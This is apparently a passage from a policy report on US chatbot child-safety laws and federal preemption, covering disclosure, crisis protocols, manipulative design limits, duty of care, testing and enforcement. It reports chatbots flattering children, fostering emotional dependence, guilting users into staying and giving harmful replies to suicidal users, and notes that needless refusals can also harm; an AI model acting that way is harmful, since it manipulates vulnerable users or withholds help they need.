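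Adam's Law uses a less intrusive method. From 2027, another California law will make device software and app stores send apps an age bracket for each user, based on the age entered during device setup. This reveals much less about users, but a 14-year-old who uses her father's laptop may be classed as an adult.

An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. Few companies will want to, because those protections include a default limit of two hours a day. The operator can lift the limit only for users it actually knows are adults.

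### Saying that the chatbot isn't human

Disclosure is the most common requirement because it costs companies little and leaves the product mostly unchanged. SB 243 requires operators to clearly tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them, and repeat the notice at least every three hours with a suggestion to take a break.

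New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to give the notice to adults as well as children, at the start of a conversation and then every three hours. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243, in contrast to New York's law, as the first to include protections tailored to minors, and notes that SB 243 includes a private right of action.

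The House's chatbot bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, has similar rules for children. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI and suggest a break after three hours, and could never claim to be licensed professionals such as doctors. The GUARD Act would require a notice at the start of each conversation with any user and forbid chatbots from claiming to be human when asked. It would also require regular reminders that the chatbot doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

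The main objection to reminding users that they are talking to an AI is that most already know. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more attached to the warmer chatbots even though they knew they were in a study of AI. In Lena's hypothetical case, SB 243's reminder would have appeared after three hours, an hour before the harmful reply, and would not have prevented it.

Disclosure may matter more to someone who is losing touch with reality or who believes a chatbot has a medical license. It is worth requiring because it costs so little, but a notice alone does very little about the harms in the lawsuits.

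### Responding to signs of crisis

SB 243 bars companies from operating a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish the protocol's details. These requirements apply to adult users as well as minors.

Adam's Law adds a requirement for children. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. It can't alert the parent if doing so would itself risk serious harm to the child. Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when they detect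 a threat, but the enacted text lets them choose the crisis line instead.

If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant messages for at least three years. That would help a family like Lena's prove its case.

Alerts can hurt the child they are meant to protect. A teenager may be suicidal because of abuse at home, or may stop confiding in anyone after one false alarm. The exception for serious harm covers abuse only if the operator knows about it. Letting operators offer a crisis line instead of alerting a parent reduces the danger, but the parent might then never learn of a real emergency. The testers who waited for ChatGPT's parental alerts and got none would not necessarily have found a violation of Adam's Law, because OpenAI could comply by providing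 direct access to a helpline.

### Limiting manipulative design

Washington State's 2026 law restricts companion chatbots' use of "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, these include mimicking a romantic partnership and asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. New York instead requires companies to add notices.

Adam's Law has a longer list. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from, for example:

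- expressing romantic interest in a child;
- claiming to be conscious or to feel emotions;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from talking to a suitable adult about safety;
- using excessive flattery;
- helping the child hide their use of it.

By default, a child can chat for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send push notifications. It also can't use memories of earlier conversations, though the law lets operators allow some memory for older teenagers if they add effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. If Lena's company had followed them, her conversation would have ended well before the fourth hour.

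A rule against flattery "disproportionate to the context" is vague, and the First Amendment makes it risky for a state to decide how much praise is too much. The law requires only reasonable measures, so one overly flattering reply shouldn't be a violation. That is a better rule than AB 1064's, because a company can show what measures it took but can't prove that its model will never misbehave. Researchers can also measure flattery across thousands of conversations, even if they disagree about a single compliment.

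The evidence supports some of these limits better than others. There is good reason to stop chatbots from making children feel guilty for saying goodbye, since the tactic keeps people talking with no obvious benefit to them. The case for limiting warmth is weaker, because Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on adults' emotional health. If operators respond to the rule on emotional support by making chatbots cold, some lonely teenagers could be worse off.

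The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would leave more of these decisions to parents. It would require AI companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). The EFF objects to the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). A parent who trusts a 17-year-old to use a chatbot privately may not want an account that treats the teenager like an eight-year-old. But parental controls don't protect children whose parents never set them up, unless the law also sets safe defaults, as California's does.

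### Owing a duty of care

A duty of care can cover foreseeable harms that legislators did not think to include in a list of forbidden behaviors. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose this duty on chatbot companies, largely because most of their child-safety features are voluntary. Companies can now drop these features quietly, but under a duty of care they would have to consider whether a court would call that unreasonable.

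Congress's main dispute over this duty began with social media. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act) by 267 to 117. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes the act as a sprawling collection of measures built around a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The package also includes the SAFE BOTs rules on chatbots.

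The House left out the duty of care in the Senate's version of KOSA. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains the difference:

| | Senate's KOSA | House's KOSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What platforms must do | Meet a "duty of care" to prevent harm to minors | Maintain and enforce reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Harms covered | Many, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety | Threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling, and financial harm from deception |

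The House and Senate bills differ in more than whether they require "care" or "reasonable policies". The House bill's list doesn't mention suicide, eating disorders or dependence, so a platform could comply without doing anything about them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors the Senate bill, said that without a duty of care, companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children".

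Critics argue that a duty to prevent depression would lead platforms to remove lawful posts about it, including posts that help people. Zach Lilly of NetChoice preferred the House version but thought that both bills wrongly treated legal speech as harmful. An industry source told Roll Call that a "reasonable" standard was more familiar to companies than a duty of care. But negligence law has used a duty of care for generations, although a legal duty to prevent anxiety would be new.

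The objection is weaker for chatbots, because changing how a model talks to a suicidal child doesn't silence another person the way deleting someone's social media post about depression does. But the child may lose useful information if the company responds to the duty by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, so a good duty of care would also treat a needless refusal as a possible harm.

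Even if the Senate won this argument, the duty might not cover a stand-alone companion app, because Roll Call describes it as a duty on social media platforms. Congress would have to explicitly extend the duty to chatbots to give Americans for Responsible Innovation what it wants.

Many of the House package's duties also depend on whether a company knows that a user is a child. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* notes that some parts of the package use a "should have known" standard for knowledge, while others use "willful disregard". If a user mentions ninth-grade homework every night, a company that should have noticed would be responsible under the "should have known" standard, but under "willful disregard" it might escape responsibility unless it had deliberately ignored the clue.

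In August, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four measures on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that this set up a clash with the House, whose package several senators had called "toothless". In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had offered another approach, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855). It would create a federal framework requiring chatbot providers to put children's safety and privacy first and to give parents more power, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Curtis was particularly concerned about children relying on chatbots for emotional support.

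California's legislators also considered a duty of care and then dropped it. Earlier versions of Adam's Law would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot didn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, and would have allowed punitive damages, according to summaries reproduced in CalMatters (2026). Neither provision is in the final law. Families can still sue for ordinary negligence, because Adam's Law leaves their other legal rights in place.

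### Testing for child safety

Adam's Law is the clearest example of a law requiring child-safety testing before release. From July 2027, operators that allow child users must assess the risks to children before offering a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize any evaluations for physical, financial, psychological and other specified harms, and describe how the operator conducted those evaluations. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it did no other tests.

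The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it identified. The law doesn't set a standard the chatbot must meet in testing or require the state's permission to launch. Because the operator has to reduce only the risks it finds, it has some reason to test less rigorously.

Independent audits are meant to catch weak assessments. An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot to the public, whichever is later. It must then have one every two years, and another before any major update that increases the risk according to its own assessment. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

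Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. The exemption saves small firms money, but it probably covers many stand-alone companion apps, which did worse than general-purpose chatbots in the tests that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed. A legislature could instead base the threshold on the number of children who use a product.

Industry objected less strongly to SB 1119 than to AB 1064. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The final version passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI supported it. This may mean that the law is sensible, that months of negotiation removed what the industry disliked most,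 or both.

California also passed SB 867, a law on toys with companion chatbots. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) lists it as enacted on the same day. The section the law adds is temporary.

### Who can enforce the laws

Rights to sue vary even between California's two laws. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. Without that minimum, a lawyer might not take a case in which the violation caused little measurable loss.

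Adam's Law sets no minimum payment for families. A child who suffers actual harm can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The right to sue covers failures such as a missing crisis protocol or default settings, or a lack of reasonable measures against romantic talk. It doesn't cover violations of the risk assessment or audit requirements. If Lena's company skipped its assessment, her parents couldn't sue under Adam's Law for that alone, though they could use the omission as evidence of negligence.

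Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in some protections for children, unless another law fills it. It deletes the special duties SB 243 gives operators toward known minors, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content. The deletion has no date of its own, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws passed in 2026. But the replacement rules don't apply until July 1.

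There is little public evidence yet about whether companies comply. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but those figures will not show how many users in crisis the chatbot missed. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (February 2026) expected more state enforcement. The best-known state cases, including Kentucky's against Character.AI and the later ones against OpenAI, rely heavily on general consumer-protection law, so they provide little evidence of how well the new chatbot statutes work.

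Other states have chosen different enforcers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that most of the proposals it reviewed put attorneys general in charge of enforcement, and a significant number also let individuals sue. A Tennessee proposal would have made some chatbot conduct a Class A felony.

### Industry's part in writing state bills

MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington among the states that enacted chatbot laws in 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's law but were easier on companies in three ways:

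- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could exclude popular ones from Google and Meta.
- The bills limited lawsuits by injured people, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's rules, for example, covered only minors who held an account.

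The exemption for built-in chatbots is the hardest to justify. A child can become as attached to a chatbot inside a social media app as to a standalone one, and the social media company may know more about the child. The limits on lawsuits are easier to defend, given the familiar argument that private suits encourage frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition replied that some attorneys general lack the staff and money to enforce such laws alone.

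Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in writing the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google belongs to, said he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

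The resemblance to Oregon's law proves little, since legislators often copy one another. The shared exemptions are better evidence of a common source because Oregon's law didn't contain them, though this doesn't show who wrote them. It is lawful and normal for a company to suggest wording to legislators, but the public can judge the suggestions better if it knows where they came from.

Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* supports federal rules that would require disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, ban gamified rewards for minors, and make chatbots pause and direct users who mention self-harm to help. These rules would protect users, but a company can support them while also asking for a definition of "chatbot" that exempts its own products.

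Some opponents of the Colorado bill thought a weak law would be worse than none, because legislators would consider the problem solved. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance made the same argument about Hawaii's bill. That might be right if a weak law blocks a stronger one for years, but California passed SB 243 in 2025 and a much stronger law 11 months later.

### Where the bills stand

| Measure | Main rule for chatbots | Position on December 5, 2026 |
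| --- | --- | --- |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | No companions for minors, with age checks and disclosure | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate |
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Disclosure, breaks and no posing as professionals | Passed the House, awaiting the Senate |
| Four Senate Commerce measures | Limits on addictive design and chatbots | Approved in committee in August |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts with parental controls | Introduced, not enacted |
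| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Federal framework for children's safety and privacy | Introduced, not enacted |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and crisis protocols | In force |
| California AB 1064 | No companions for minors if capable of listed harms | Vetoed in 2025 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Risk assessments, safe defaults and limits on manipulation | Enacted, with most duties from July 2027 |
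| New York's companion law | Disclosure and crisis protocols for all users | In force |
| Washington's companion law | Disclosure and limits on manipulation | Enacted in 2026 |

The federal bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. In November, Mollenkamp reported that some senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) had already reported that key senators gave the House package little chance in its current form, so any agreement would probably have to settle the dispute over a duty of care.

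### Who is left out

Many of the people in the lawsuits were adults, so bills that protect only minors would not have helped them. They include the Connecticut man whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly intensified and the Florida pastor who says he delayed medical care. Teenagers protected by Adam's Law lose most of that protection when they turn 18, although their risk of suicide doesn't suddenly fall.

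Hawley's first version of the GUARD Act would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it encouraged suicide, whatever the user's age. The committee's version applies only when the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors.

Legislators have some reason to treat adults differently from children. Adults have a stronger claim to decide whom or what to talk to, and courts are more willing to accept limits on speech that protect children. But adults can still talk to a chatbot that has to refer them to crisis services or is barred from posing as a doctor. SB 243 and New York's law already require crisis protocols for all users. Winters and colleagues also wrote their model bill to protect everyone, though they acknowledge that children are particularly susceptible to harm.

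People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot get even less protection. Adam's Law lets a harmed child, or a parent acting for that child, sue. But if a chatbot encourages violence and the child then attacks a classmate, it gives the classmate no new claim. The classmate would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability.

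## Federal law against state law

Most people whom a chatbot injures directly would sue under state law, and so would a classmate hurt by a child who uses one. Nearly all the duties that legislatures have imposed on AI companies, such as California's risk assessments and New York's crisis protocols, are also state law. The most ambitious federal proposals haven't passed. But a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, so an act of Congress with a preemption clause could override many of the enacted rules, even if it didn't replace them.

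### Floors, ceilings and bans

If Congress required chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, California could still require hourly reminders if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress could also ban state rules on reminders without writing one of its own, in which case no company would have to show any.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a compromise shortly before the House passed its children's package, the KIDS Act, changed that bill to allow stricter state laws too. Representative Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, said states could even impose the duty of care that the House left out.

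The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) goes much further. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. On catastrophic risk, federal duties for large developers would replace state development rules. But the draft doesn't require anyone to test a chatbot for emotional dependence or its replies to suicidal users, so it would block some state rules on those subjects without replacing them.

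The draft leaves in place state laws on offering a product to the public, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a chatbot law can also require changes to how a company trains or tests its model. Adam's Law, for example, requires a risk assessment before a companion chatbot's release. If a small app runs on a model that Google has already released, the app's assessment comes after the model's deployment, so the requirement would probably still apply. If OpenAI launched a new model and a companion chatbot together, it could argue that the same assessment was part of development. If a court agreed, the small company would have to do the assessment and OpenAI would not.

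Critics disagree about how many laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* states that the draft wouldn't override existing state laws, but the draft's text forbids states to "continue in effect" any law it covers. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent for interpreting it. He doubts that courts would limit the phrase to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

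The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. It expressly lets states protect minors, including through age checks and rules about self-harm, so Adam's Law should survive. Rules that protect adults are less secure, because the bill's definition of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation", even if no catastrophe was possible. A state could require developers to report failures of their suicide safeguards for children, but perhaps not for adults.

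The word "new" is ambiguous, because it could mean only duties that states adopt after the act passes, which would leave California's SB 53 in force. But the sponsors intend to preempt SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names it as a target, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The timing is a bigger problem, because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety framework. If SB 53 were preempted immediately, there might be no American law requiring a framework in the meantime.

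In November, Trahan proposed turning this clause into a floor as well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, and the bill would override weaker ones. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might, for example, require incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has been hurt. That deadline is shorter than the federal bill's 72 hours, but the requirement covers fewer incidents.

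### Could injured people still sue?

| Proposal | Effect on state AI rules | Ordinary injury lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 moratorium | Ban, with almost nothing in its place | Mostly survive as generally applicable law |
| AI LEAD Act | Floor | Survive alongside a new federal claim |
| Great American AI Act draft | Ceiling on catastrophic risk, ban on other rules about development | Survive under an express exception |
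| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Should survive as generally applicable law |
| KIDS Act | Floor, according to Pallone | Probably survive |

The Great American AI Act draft protects lawsuits most clearly. Its preemption clause preserves "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", which includes ordinary negligence claims. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws but does not mention the common law. That omission could matter because the act displaces any state "requirement" in the three areas it covers.

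In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a medical device law included the duties that people enforce through injury lawsuits. A catheter had burst in a patient's artery, but he couldn't sue over its design because the FDA had approved the device before sale. An AI developer might argue that a verdict against it for hiding a catastrophic danger amounts to a state disclosure requirement. The exception for general laws should defeat that argument, but Congress could prevent the argument by naming injury lawsuits in the text.

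A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court upheld a verdict for a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an FDA-approved drug. The law on drugs had no preemption clause like the one for devices. People who want an FDA for AI should therefore look closely at how any bill handles preemption, since pre-market approval can block victims' lawsuits if Congress doesn't preserve them.

Exempting ordinary lawsuits from preemption also doesn't protect new liability laws written for AI. New Jersey's A5607 covers injuries from using a chatbot, so it would probably survive the Great American AI Act draft. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill is more vulnerable because it treats developing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would also remove one ordinary claim by giving careless verifiers immunity.

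Mary Graw Leary, a law professor quoted by Roll Call, fears that social media companies would use the KIDS Act to defend themselves in court. A company could tell a jury that it had the "reasonable policies" Congress asked for. Complying with a safety law usually helps a defendant but doesn't decide the case, so the act would give companies only partial protection unless it made compliance a complete defense.

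### The attempts to stop state AI laws

The broadest attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill. Negotiators cut it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out.

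President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes his demand for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state systems. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order used indirect methods. It told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband program.

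California was the state most exposed to Trump's executive order because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order also called for a bill that would override state AI laws but exempt lawful child-safety rules, so chatbot laws for minors were never its main target.

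The first big court fight was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had postponed the original law in 2025, before either suit.

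On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement suggesting that a law like Colorado's original act could conflict with federal rules and so be invalid. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Courts decide whether a state law conflicts with a federal one, so a policy statement can't settle that question.

The White House has also pressured state legislators. It called a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, "unfixable". The bill would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Fiefia withdrew it but plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

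By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of the preemption clauses described here. Neither the Justice Department's task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling by late November. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't displace any state law.

The defense bill is again a possible route. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions. None is devoted to AI or children's online safety, but the last, "Other Matters", could include provisions on almost any subject.

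Bills that don't pass by early January will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. A deal will then be hard to reach. Democrats are likely to want strong federal duties in exchange for preemption, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

### One national rule or fifty?

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made the industry's case at a debate on December 1. He said that states might define AI products differently, and that some laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the information they can use to do it. He also argued that these differences hurt small businesses most and that some services might leave states with difficult rules.

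Supporters of a national rule also point out that chatbots cross state lines, so California's rules can change a product used in Ohio, where people can't vote for California's legislators. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) and refused to strike down a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold there, although most of the affected farms were in other states. After that decision, AI companies have a better chance of persuading Congress than a court to block state rules.

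Bullock makes a stronger case for federal rules by arguing that only the federal government has the staff and expertise to oversee frontier models. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards.

Bullock also describes what happened without such a law. In June 2026, federal officials who were worried about hacking used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and in practice Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock still opposes the draft as written because it displaces too many state laws. He would accept a trade in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on the same subject.

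The main argument for state action is speed, and the states have already moved faster than Congress on chatbots. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also called the states "laboratories of democracy". For example, once California's two-hour default limit takes effect, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in states without a limit. A federal ceiling adopted now would end that comparison before researchers could learn from it.

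States have also traditionally controlled injury law, and federal law that displaces it can leave victims without a remedy. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination, even though nuclear safety is a federal responsibility. Congress had provided no federal remedy for the victims, and the court doubted that Congress had meant to leave them without one.

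Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Companies would then have a common standard, and children in California would lose little. But states could still pass stricter rules, so the proposal can't guarantee the uniformity that Schruers wants.

### One chatbot in fifty states

Suppose a company with 20 employees offers one companion chatbot in every state, and each state has its own rules on age and testing. Many of the differences are easy to handle. If one state requires a reminder every three hours and another requires one every hour, the company can show it hourly in every state. If only California limits children to two hours a day, the company can apply that limit only there.

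Conflicting rules on age checks are harder to follow. In a hypothetical case, one state requires a company to check identification and keep proof for a year, while another forbids it to keep any. The company can follow each state's rule for that state's residents. But if a resident of the first state signs up while staying in the second, and both laws apply, the company can't obey both. A federal minimum wouldn't necessarily help, because both state laws could exceed it and still contradict each other. Congress would have to choose one rule or say which state's law applies.

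Running different tests for each state doesn't have to cost much. Belli and colleagues reported a cost of roughly a dollar per conversation, so 3,000 conversations for each of the fifty states would cost about $150,000. Outside audits could cost much more. If each state required its own $100,000 audit, a company would pay $5 million, which might put it out of business. It would pay only $100,000 if every state accepted the same audit. States could agree to do that without Congress, although getting fifty legislatures to agree would take time.

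A ban like the 2025 moratorium would save this company nearly all of these costs, but it would leave children protected by little more than ordinary injury law. A federal ceiling would also save money, and its effect on safety would depend on how strict Congress made it. With a federal floor, the company would still need a lawyer to follow changes in state law.

The case for one national rule is much stronger for the frontier model underneath the chatbot. Its developer can't easily train a different model for each state, and a virus made with its help wouldn't stay within one state. Fiefia made a similar division at the debate, leaving catastrophic risks to Congress and children's safety to the states. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division, but Congress should keep the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

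None of these proposals would give the company completely uniform rules. If its chatbot injured one teenager in Ohio and another in Oregon, the two families could still face different rules on fault, damages and time limits. Carmakers and toymakers already sell the same products nationwide despite those differences.
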